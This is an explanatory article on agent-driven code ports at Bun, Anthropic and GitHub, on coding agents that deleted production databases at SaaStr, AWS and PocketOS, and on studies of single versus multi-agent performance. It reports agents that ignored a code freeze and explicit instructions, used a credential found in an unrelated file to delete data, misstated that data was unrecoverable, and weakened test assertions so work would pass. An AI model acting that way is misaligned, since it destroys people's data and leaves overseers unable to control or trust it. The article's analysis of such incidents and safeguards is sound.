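Once it could, the agents turned to the test suite, starting with about 100 randomly chosen test files at a time. Some of these tests use up every available network connection, write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes, so agents running them side by side could easily disrupt one another's work. Sumner wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'", so he used a Linux feature that limits each group of processes to a share of the memory and processor. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

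The last stage ran on the project's continuous integration servers, which automatically build and test the program on each operating system. In the first run, 972 of more than 4,000 test files had failures. Two days later the number had fallen to 23, and a day and a half after that, everything passed on Linux. On 14 May, 11 days after the start, the port passed the whole suite on Linux, macOS and Windows, and Sumner merged it. On Linux the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million assertions, the individual statements of what a result should be. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted a test to make the suite pass, and that he checked by hand that the tests had run.

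The test suite was such a good verifier partly because of the language it was written in. Bun's tests are JavaScript and TypeScript programs that Bun itself runs, so they don't refer to its internal Zig code, and the team could use them unchanged to test the Rust version. If the tests had been written in Zig and called Bun's internal functions, the agents would also have had to rewrite the tests that checked their work.

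The port cost around $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers, or about 31 cents per line of Zig. Mitchell Hashimoto, a well-known programmer whom Orosz quotes, called this "an incredible deal" compared with an engineer's salary, and added that Fable is best at focused tasks with a clear measure of success. Orosz similarly says that repeating this with other software would take a motivated engineer who knows the program very well, money to spend on an uncertain result, and an extremely robust test suite. Sumner was that engineer for Bun, and he watched the agents' output on most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. He read much of the Rust side by side with the Zig, and for the rest he checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences.

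### Nineteen regressions

Sumner had merged the port but wasn't yet confident enough to release it. Users of the test version and others found 19 regressions, which the team has fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently.

One involved a check that stops the program if something that should be true isn't. In the Zig code, this check first added a file to the records that let a web page update as its programmer edits it, then tested the result. Zig runs the code inside such a check in every version of the program. The agents chose a Rust instruction that is left out of the version users get, so that version no longer added the file. The programmers' debugging version still behaved correctly, so nobody testing that version would have noticed.

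Another came from a placeholder number. Bun stores long file names in blocks of up to 2,048, but an agent set the limit to 64 and noted in a comment that this was temporary until a later phase. The change got past two reviewers and the full test suite despite the comment. It cut the number of names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects needed more.

The others Sumner describes are smaller. Bun crashed on text files in one format if they ended with a stray byte, which the Zig version had ignored. In another, Bun displayed a letter meant as a formatting instruction, so the package name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr".

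An improvement could also make a test fail. One test gave Bun a settings file with 25,000 layers of nesting and passed only if Bun reported an error. The Rust version failed because it used memory more efficiently and read the whole file.

Rust's protection against memory mistakes has gaps in the new Bun. Programmers can mark a block of Rust code as "unsafe", which permits operations that the compiler can't fully check. In July, about 4% of Bun's Rust, or some 27,000 of 780,000 lines, was inside such blocks. More than three quarters of the blocks were a single line, usually a call to a C library or a piece of data from one. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the project's history, shows that just before the merge the agents made 255 commits in one campaign to reduce unsafe code. Sumner expects the share to continue to fall, but not to zero, because Bun will keep using C and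 C++ libraries.

The 4% understates what can still go wrong, since a mistake in one unsafe line can corrupt data that safe code elsewhere relies on. But such mistakes could occur anywhere in the old program, and Zig has no marker to show a reviewer where to look. After the merge, the team put the port through 11 rounds of automated security review and began fuzzing its parsers, the parts of Bun that read code and settings files. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether any break it. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

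The new version seems clearly better than the old. By July it had fixed 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the last Zig release, some of them through work after the merge. In a test that bundles the same project 2,000 times, the old version ended up using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609. The new version was also 2% to 5% faster in Sumner's benchmarks. Claude Code switched to it on 17 June, about five weeks after the merge, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of the program.

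### Building a test when there is none

Few programs have a test suite like Bun's. Anthropic's guide suggests sorting the existing tests into those that use the program from outside and those that depend on its internal parts. The outside ones can be rewritten to run on both versions. The guide then recommends having adversarial agents compare the rewritten tests with the originals to make sure they are just as strict. To confirm that the tests catch errors, it also recommends running them on the old program, which should pass, and on a deliberately broken one, which should fail.

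Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, had no existing test suite when he moved an internal tool from Python to TypeScript. Hundreds of agents wrote 165,000 lines over a weekend. Because Krieger was also redesigning the program, nobody could compare the two versions line by line, as Sumner's reviewers did. He ran the entire migration three times, improving the rules between attempts, and kept only the third result.

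To judge the result, Claude wrote a script that ran both versions through seven realistic scenarios and compared everything they printed. Krieger treated any difference as a bug. After all seven matched, Claude designed a larger set of tests and ran it four nights in a row, fixing what broke. The seven scenarios covered only a small part of what people do with a program of that size, and the nightly runs found small annoyances that the scenarios had missed.

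The guide says that the worst outcome of a migration is now having to delete the new code and start again. This is true only until customers depend on the new code, as they did with Anthropic's next large rewrite.

### Moving the Messages API

An API is an interface through which one program uses another. An online shop's software, for example, sends a request to the Messages API when it needs an answer from Claude. Anthropic's own products, including Claude Code, also use this API. Code on Anthropic's servers checks each request, converts it into the form the model needs and sends the reply back.

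That code was in Python, which is convenient to write but needs far more processor time than Rust for this work. Traffic to the API grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026, according to Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026), so waste on each request had become expensive. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. Anthropic switched public traffic over in September and announced the finished migration on 25 November. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that the months after the first version were spent on testing and human review, and that the new version uses about 70% less processor time per request.

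An answer is often much easier to check than to find, as with a sudoku, and Bun's tests made the port a problem of this kind. Anthropic found that its new API code was harder to check than to write, because users relied on quirks that no test covered, as they do with most software that has been in use for a while. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, recalls porting a blogging program in 2017, long before agents, when its owners' old web addresses, visual themes and passwords all had to keep working. With the API, a customer's program might send a number as text, or look for a particular phrase in an error message. If the Python version had always allowed this, the customer would have no reason to think it was a mistake, and might not remember doing it.

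In April, the Rust version passed about 98% of its tests. But when Anthropic compared them, the two versions gave matching outputs for only about a quarter of real production inputs.

The first percentage is a share of tests, and the second is a share of the production inputs that Anthropic compared. If a suite has 1,000 tests and the new version fails 20 of them, its pass rate is 98%. But if one of those 20 tests covers a default setting that three quarters of real requests use, all of those requests will come out differently, and the match rate will be 25%. A failed test lowers the pass rate by the same amount whether the feature is common or rare, but the match rate falls further when the feature is common. Quirks that the suite doesn't cover can lower the match rate further without affecting the pass rate.

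A strict comparison counts any difference as a mismatch, even a harmless one such as an extra space, so the low match rate doesn't mean that three quarters of customers would have received wrong answers. Someone still has to check each difference to know whether it is harmless.

The 98% was too high. An audit found more than 100 weakened assertions in the tests. For example, a strict test might send an incomplete request and require one exact error message. If somebody changes the test to accept any error, the new version can pass with the wrong message, and a customer's program that looks for the right one will break. The number of tests stays the same, but the pass rate goes up. Agents told to make tests pass have an obvious reason to loosen them, just as the agents on Bun had a reason to write stubs. The Bun agents had less opportunity to loosen tests, because Bun's suite already ran on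 both versions and nobody had to translate it.

### Comparing the two versions on live requests

Anthropic therefore used the old API to verify the new one. This is an established method for replacing part of a live system, and GitHub released a tool for it, Scientist, in 2016. The system gives each request to both versions and records whether their answers match. It sends customers only the old version's answer, so they never see the new version's mistakes. Customers unknowingly supply the test cases, including some that no programmer would have thought of.

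Running Claude twice for every Messages API request would be very expensive. It would also ruin the comparison, because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so two runs usually give different answers even when the code around the model is identical.

The comparison doesn't need a second run of the model because the API's own code runs before and after the model. Before the model runs, both versions can turn the same request into model input, and a program can compare the two inputs. Afterwards, the system can give both versions the same recorded output and compare their replies. Any difference then comes from the code, not from randomness in the model. During these trials, the new version also has to skip anything with effects beyond the reply, or it might, for example, bill the customer a second time.

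With this much traffic, one fault can cause far too many mismatches to read one by one, so they need to be grouped by likely cause. A fault is also much easier to fix when an agent can reproduce it reliably with a small example, because the agent can try a correction, run the example on both versions and see whether they now agree. Anthropic had teams of Claude agents track down the differences and fix them. Each mismatch helped the agents in the same way a failing test had on Bun, except that the correct output came from the old API instead of a test author.

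This method also copies the old version's bugs, since they count as correct behaviour. This is often right for an API, because customers may have written software that relies on a bug. But the method can't show whether the old behaviour was good, or reveal a difference that depends on a request nobody sent during the comparison. It also provides little evidence of how the new version will perform when it handles all the traffic.

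Bun's 19 regressions were the same sort of problem on a smaller scale, since its users also relied on behavior that 1.4 million assertions had missed. Bun's team learned about at least some of the regressions from users who had hit them, whereas comparing the old and new versions on live requests can find such faults while the old version is still handling those requests. This comparison would have been harder for Bun, because it runs on other people's computers and much of what it does there, such as installing packages and writing files, changes the machine.

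### GitHub's gradual port

GitHub was more cautious in porting the Copilot runtime, the program that runs its coding agent, from TypeScript to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a port that ended with 800,000 lines of Rust in production. That is about the size of the new Bun, but the port took about 14.5 weeks. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub added the Rust code in 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions during the port.

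Headlines credited the port to one engineer and $120,000 worth of tokens, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026). Toub says, a little more carefully, that a single developer did most of it in a few months while the rest of the team kept adding features. The work must have been hard for the human reviewers, because the pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each if they contained all of the Rust.

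GitHub's approach needed temporary code to connect the TypeScript and Rust parts of one program, the kind of code Sumner had wanted to avoid. But it let the team put part of the new code into use before the rest was written. If a release went wrong, the team had a limited amount of new Rust to search, and the TypeScript that the Rust had replaced was still in version control.

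## Deleted databases and outages caused by coding agents

While agents ported Bun and the Messages API, the old versions kept running, so mistakes mostly wasted computing time or, when agents in a shared folder discarded one another's changes, destroyed some unfinished work. The agents in the following three incidents could delete things in systems that people were using. Programmers call such a system "production" and normally test changes on a separate development or staging system first.

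### Replit's agent and the SaaStr database

Replit runs a service on which people build apps by describing what they want to an agent, a practice known as vibe coding. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app this way. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. By SaaStr's count, he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. A file of standing instructions also told the agent to show him every proposed change and wait for permission.

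During the freeze, the agent queried the database and got nothing back. It then ran the command "npm run db:push", according to *Artificial intelligence* on the German technology site heise. In projects of this kind, that command usually changes a database's structure to match the code, which can delete tables. The production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies, was deleted.

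When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had "panicked" and had broken his instructions. It called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", according to Fortune (2025), and wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, described a rollback feature that covered database changes, and Lemkin got the data back. He called the app a demo, although the data was real, and estimated that he had lost about 100 hours of work.

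The agent's confession is weak evidence of what went wrong. A model asked why it did something writes a plausible answer from the text in its context, which by then included the customer's angry messages. The same agent was wrong about the rollback, and SaaStr notes that it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. If the database already looked empty before the command ran, either the query was faulty or the data had disappeared earlier, and we can't tell which from the confession.

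The agent changed things it had been told to leave alone, and nothing except those instructions prevented it from doing so. Replit used one database for previews, testing and production, which Lemkin hadn't realised. The code freeze was only text in the agent's context, and SaaStr maintains that Replit offered no way to enforce one.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit promised Lemkin compensation and began to separate development from production databases for all its customers. According to Replit's documentation, its agent now cannot modify the production database and can read only a copy of it. Changes to the database's structure reach production when the user publishes the app, after a step that flags possible data loss and asks for approval. Users will still lose a column's data if they rename the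 column and don't confirm the rename when asked. Replit's *Data recovery* describes how to restore the production database to an earlier point, up to seven days back on one of the paid plans.

### Kiro and Amazon's cost tool

Amazon sells a coding agent called Kiro and also uses it internally. In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, let Kiro make changes to a live system. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Replacing a broken environment is a common repair, but it is a bad idea while customers are using the service.

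Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls", not AI, in a published rebuttal. It said that the disruption affected one service, a tool for tracking AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. The newspaper's sources said that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that AWS normally requires.

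The newspaper also reported a second incident involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false" and later told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

Amazon's statement leaves out what the engineers asked Kiro to do, what Kiro reported afterwards, and how they restored the service. Amazon and its critics disagree less about the cause than it seems, since neither disputes that Kiro was involved or that the permissions were too broad. Amazon's new safeguards, which include mandatory peer review for production access, seem consistent with its claim of user error, though The Decoder suggests some tension between the two. A company that had given somebody too much access would add the same safeguards. Amazon's other argument, that any developer tool could have caused the same problem, is weaker. An ordinary script deletes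 only what its author told it to, but an agent can choose to delete something nobody had in mind when they gave it access.

An agent can also contribute to an outage without touching the live system. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) links the trouble to inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an old internal wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that somebody removed the reference before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI. If an engineer followed bad advice, limits on the agent's permissions would not have helped.

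### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The incident at PocketOS is unusually well documented because both PocketOS and the company that hosted its data published detailed accounts. PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the PocketOS staging system. The founder of PocketOS describes what happened next in a post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

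The agent came across a login credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. To do this it needed a token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Jer Crane had created the token for adding and removing web addresses, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, and within nine seconds the production database was gone, along with the backups Railway stored in the same volume.

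The agent had no sign that it had made a mistake, since the API accepts correct and disastrous deletions alike. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether production used the same volume. It also quoted a rule it had broken, which prohibited destructive commands. The rule's wording covers only Git commands, and this wasn't one, but its purpose clearly applied here too. Crane's own project instructions were broader and included an emphatic ban on guessing.

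On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane restored a backup that was three months old, then spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

The deleted data was recoverable. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate off-site disaster backups for every customer, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware also reported that PocketOS had its data back. The harm was therefore limited to a weekend of emergency work for PocketOS and its customers, and probably the loss of some customer goodwill.

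Crane and Railway disagree about how far a token's powers can be limited. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers over an account. Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, such as staging, but concedes that Railway hadn't made this choice obvious. Crane was wrong that a token can't be limited to one environment, but he seems to be right that it can't be limited to certain operations, since none of the limits Abdelwahab lists would allow a program to change web addresses and forbid it to delete a volume.

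Railway is more at fault for the deletion itself. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume through the API eleven days before the PocketOS incident, and a Railway employee confirmed in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the 48-hour delay applied only to the website. Railway extended the delay to the API after the PocketOS incident.

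### Protections that don't depend on the agent's judgement

Lemkin and Crane had both given their agents clear written instructions. A better model might have followed them, but newer models still make mistakes of this kind, though fewer on the whole. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test one in July 2026 and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data. It is safer to set up systems so that an agent's bad decision can't do much harm than to rely on a better model.

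Separate databases would have saved Lemkin's data. PocketOS did have separate staging and production systems, but one token worked on both, so an agent assigned to staging could destroy production. Separation protects production only if the agent cannot get credentials for it, including tokens it was never given but could find in a programmer's files. Railway now offers agents a connection that a person approves in a web browser, with short-lived tokens and nothing stored on disk. An agent that can also run ordinary commands on the same computer could still find an old token, as the one at PocketOS did. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in claiming that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

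Toolmakers can also remove the dangerous command. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) announces that Prisma, whose software connects programs to databases, dropped its database reset command from version 8. An agent could still write the deletion itself, but it would be less likely to wipe a database as a side effect of a routine step.

When prevention fails, recovery depends on a copy that the agent cannot delete. The backups inside PocketOS's volume protected it against a bad edit but not against the loss of the volume, while the copies at another site survived. Railway's 48-hour delay before deleting a volume gives similar protection more cheaply, and the company emails the owner a link to cancel the deletion. The delay can confuse people. One user, meirelon, kept repeating a deletion because the volume still appeared in the list (*Detached volumes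 can't be deleted*). The delay also doesn't help an owner whose agent has erased records inside a volume that still exists. Recovering those records requires earlier copies of the data, like those Replit keeps.

### Whether people read what they approve

A person who had to approve each destructive command could have stopped all three deletions, provided they understood what the command would do. In *Human-in-the-loop theater*, the software consultancy Thoughtworks warns that a human can remain in an agent's loop only as an empty approval step, but it doesn't measure the problem. Salesforce's figures on review time come closer to measuring it, since they suggested that people had stopped properly reading the largest changes. Those reviewers were working at their own pace, though, and someone who has to answer an agent's prompts all day, most of them harmless, has even more reason to stop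 reading.

At PocketOS, a programmer who knew that the agent was working in staging could have read the whole command and still approved it. The command identified the volume by a code beginning "3d2c42fb" and did not mention production.

Crane proposes that anyone deleting a volume should have to type its name, or confirm by email or text message. Typing the name is better than clicking "yes", because the person has to find out which volume it is. But an agent can type a name too, so the confirmation has to go through a channel that the agent can't use. AWS chose to have a second person approve changes, someone who hasn't already approved a long run of the same agent's requests. Such checks will probably work best if they are rare, and Railway's website already groups changes so that a customer can review them together before they take effect.

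### Incidents without a rate

These incidents show what agents can do with too much access, but not how often they do it. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security, so it has an interest in the subject, but the bigger problem is that the count comes without the total number of agent actions that could have caused such harm. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if that total were a million, and about one in 5.3 million if it were a billion. The higher rate would be alarming in a tool that works all day, while the lower one might be better than a tired engineer's.

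The figure of 188 is uncertain too. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their outages, so many cases probably never become public. Those that do are often striking and hard to check. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season. People are unlikely to report cases where an agent deleted the right files.

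A useful rate would count only the occasions when an agent could have done serious damage, and would be compared with the same rate for people. Amazon has said it saw no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It is one of the few organisations that could publish the numbers, since it presumably records the changes its engineers and agents make to live systems.

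## Controlled comparisons of one agent with several

None of the projects described so far shows whether several agents do better than one, because nobody gave the same job to a single agent with the same budget. Researchers who have made that comparison on smaller tasks have mostly found that one agent does about as well as a team, or better, unless the task divides easily. This seems to conflict with the use of dozens or hundreds of agents in coding projects.

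### Opposite advice in June 2025

In June 2025, Anthropic published an account of its research system. On the company's own test, a Claude Opus 4 agent leading subagents that ran the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. The same month, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published an essay called "Don't Build Multi-Agents".

Yan objected that agents lose context when they hand work to one another. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a discussion with Yan, compares this to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as it passes from person to person. It gives the example of agents building a copy of the video game Flappy Bird. If one agent draws the background and another draws the bird, neither knows what style the other has chosen, and somebody has to combine two pieces that don't match. Programming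 involves many small decisions like this that nobody writes down. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the essay, Yan wanted agents to share the full record of their work, not just individual messages.

The two companies disagreed less than it seemed. Anthropic's subagents searched and read, which several agents can do at once without interfering with each other. Yan was mainly concerned with code, where the pieces have to fit together. Anthropic also acknowledged that much of its multi-agent system's advantage came from using more tokens, so the 90.2% figure doesn't show how the system would have done with only as many tokens as a single agent used.

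### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Also in 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues published the first large study of how teams of AI agents fail. They collected more than 1,600 records of teams built with seven popular software frameworks. With the help of human experts, they identified 14 types of failure from 150 of these records, according to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026).

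*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the three groups these types of failure fall into. Some come from the design of the team, such as unclear roles or instructions. Others arise between agents, which misunderstand one another or work from different versions of the facts. The rest are failures to check the result properly. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not prevent all of these failures, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly organised group.

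*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) later applied the same categories to newer models investigating faults in computer systems. Incorrect verification, in which an agent approves a wrong result, was the type of failure that best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since a run that ends with a wrong answer has usually passed some check. But the finding fits what happened at Bun and the Messages API, where reviewers or tests failed to catch faults.

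The catalogue covers only teams, so it can't show whether a single agent would have avoided these failures. Answering that question requires running both on the same tasks.

### One agent against four kinds of team

The largest study of this kind is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT. It defines an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents, and E is the environment they share, such as a website or a folder of code. C determines which agents can send messages to which. Ω is the overall policy, which sets how to combine the agents' results, whether an orchestrator can overrule a worker, what the agents remember between rounds and when to stop.

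Kim and colleagues kept the tools and prompts the same and changed only the language model and the arrangement:

- A single agent works alone.
- Three independent agents work separately, and the harness joins their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs three workers for up to five rounds and checks what they send back.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds.
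- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also send one another a limited number of messages.

They tested these with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. One model was withdrawn before they reached the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The table gives the single agents' average score on each benchmark and the relative change with the best and worst teams.

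| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | centralised, +80.8% | independent, +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | decentralised, +9.2% | independent, −35% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | decentralised, +5.6% | independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | independent, +1.7% | centralised, −19.2% |
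| Bug fixing (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | hybrid, −2.1% | independent, −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | hybrid, −39.1% | independent, −70.0% |

On financial analysis, the centralised teams scored 63.1% on average, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. One agent could read a company's official filings while another read the news and a third looked at its operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and covered each in less depth.

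In PlanCraft, an agent has to make an object in Minecraft. A single agent made a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third craft the wall. Each step depends on the one before, so the extra agents had nothing useful to do and used up the budget on messages. Across all the benchmarks and arrangements, teams performed almost the same as single agents on average (−0.3%).

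Kim and colleagues meant to give every arrangement the same computing budget, and report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Judging from some of their other figures, however, the budgets seem to have been unequal. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the three workers in a centralised team could take 45 between them. Centralised teams also succeeded about as often as single agents overall but had only a third as many successes per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. The extra computing makes the teams' losses more striking, but it may also explain some of their gain on financial analysis.

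### The 45% limit and the cost of tools

According to Kim and colleagues, adding agents usually stops helping once a single agent can do about 45% of the tasks. A strong agent leaves fewer failures for a team to correct, but the team needs just as much coordination.

The statistical support for this is weaker than the paper suggests. The 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark tend to be similar, so they are not independent. When Kim and colleagues accounted for that similarity, the effect of adding agents to an already strong single agent was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105, above the usual 0.05 threshold). The result they cite as having survived the stricter test is that configurations score higher where single agents score higher, which is expected and doesn't show that teams stop helping.

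A simpler check gave the 45% rule better support. On bug fixing and command-line tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 cases. Some of that is probably luck, because each score came from just 20 tasks, and the best of four uncertain team scores will easily beat a low single-agent score and rarely beat a high one. In three of the nine gains that the rule predicted, the team solved only one more task than the single agent. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, published in July 2026, Kim and colleagues call the limit "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

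The 45% limit seems right, and it also depends on the model. The strongest models in the main experiment were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Newer models solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified, so a team of agents can add little on that benchmark. On harder work, a single agent may still score well below 45%.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams lose more on tasks that require many tools. They attribute this to splitting a fixed budget among several agents, which leaves each with too little to work through a complicated set of tools. This effect was also not statistically significant under the stricter test (p = 0.205), and two benchmarks in the table don't fit the pattern. Decentralised teams did better than single agents on Workbench, which has the most tools of any benchmark (16), while centralised teams did much worse than single agents on Terminal-Bench,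 which has two.

### What it means to amplify an error 17.2 times

Kim and colleagues also measured error amplification, and report a factor of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. These factors can't be ratios of failure rates, because single agents failed about 53% of tasks overall, and even a team that failed every task would have less than twice that failure rate.

The study measures amplification in two ways. The task-level measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Independent teams failed about 63% of tasks, so their ratio is about 1.2. The paper gives a range of 1.1 to 1.3 for teams in general.

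The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from the trace-level measure, which uses the tokens in each run's record to estimate how much extra work the agents' failures to coordinate cause. A single agent scores 1 by definition, hybrid teams score 5.1 and decentralised teams 7.8. A high score means that a mistake led to a lot of wasted work, though the final answer might still be right.

The 17.2 figure also depends on how Kim and colleagues set up the independent teams. Those agents never exchanged messages, so they could not mislead one another. The harness joined their three answers without checking them, so their mistakes went straight into the final answer. A harness that takes a vote, runs tests, or asks another model to choose, as Augment's did, would probably let far fewer mistakes through.

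An orchestrator can catch a worker's mistake before another agent builds on it. This seems to have helped most when agents overlooked facts they had already established. The rate of such errors was 8.3% in centralised teams and between 15.8% and 25.2% in the baseline. But fewer amplified errors didn't clearly lead to more completed tasks. Decentralised teams succeeded slightly more often overall than centralised ones, and error amplification did not predict a team's success once Kim and colleagues controlled for other measures.

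### What the study can predict

Kim and colleagues used their results to build a statistical model that predicts how well a configuration will do. They cross-validated it by fitting it to some of the configurations and checking its predictions on the others. Its R² was 0.373, so it explained about 37% of the variation in success rates. A version that used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little.

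The statistical model was better at choosing between arrangements. It picked the best one in 87% of the cases not used to fit it, compared with 20% for random guessing. But those cases came from the same six benchmarks as the fitting data, which already showed that teams do well at financial analysis and badly in Minecraft. The model was poor at predicting success rates on a benchmark left out entirely. Kim and colleagues also tried three newer language models on web research. The statistical model predicted that a hybrid team would be best with all three, but a centralised or decentralised team did best each time.

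The 87% is therefore useful for tasks that closely resemble one of the six benchmarks, but it is not evidence about a new kind of work, such as running a laboratory. All six benchmarks run entirely on computers, and Kim and colleagues list robotic control among the settings that still need testing.

### Why passing messages can lose information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more directly. They limited the number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers, and gave a team the same total as a single agent, divided among its members. The agents had no tools and answered questions that required several facts in sequence. To say where a museum's architect went to school, to take an invented example, a model first has to work out who the architect was.

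Tran and Kiela begin with a mathematical argument. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M a message that one agent writes from C and passes to another. A result called the data processing inequality then says that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The message can't tell us more about the answer than the text it came from. The reason is simple. Anything the second agent can work out from the message, an agent with the full text could also work out, by writing the same message and then ignoring everything else. So the lowest possible error rate with the full text is never higher than with the message.

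The argument assumes an agent that makes perfect use of what it sees, but real models overlook things in long or confusing text. It also assumes that the message contains nothing the single agent lacked, but a worker that searches a different database can bring back new information, as Anthropic's subagents do.

In the experiments, single agents mostly did at least as well as any of the five kinds of team. With 1,000 thinking tokens, single agents answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, and the best kind of team, which used debate, answered 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the scores were almost equal, at 42.6% for single agents and 42.3% for the best team. In one of the exceptions, on the harder of the two sets of questions, debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% at one token budget, while a single agent scored 41.9%, or 45.5% with a prompt that encouraged it to think for longer.

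The errors help explain these results. On 1,175 of the harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 389 right as a single agent and 337 as a team whose members worked in sequence. The team got 72 questions right that the single agent got wrong, but lost 124 that the single agent had answered correctly. The team's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other named things as the single agent's. Sometimes this turned up an answer that the single agent never considered, but often the team drifted away from the question. In 23 cases, the team found the right answer while working and then gave a different one.

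Tran and Kiela also damaged the text to test when a team would do better than a single agent. The single agent still did better when they replaced 30% of the words or word fragments with random ones, but at 70% a team of agents working in sequence was clearly better. Deleting text or adding irrelevant sentences didn't have this effect. Dividing the reasoning into steps seems to help when misleading material could disrupt a single line of thought.

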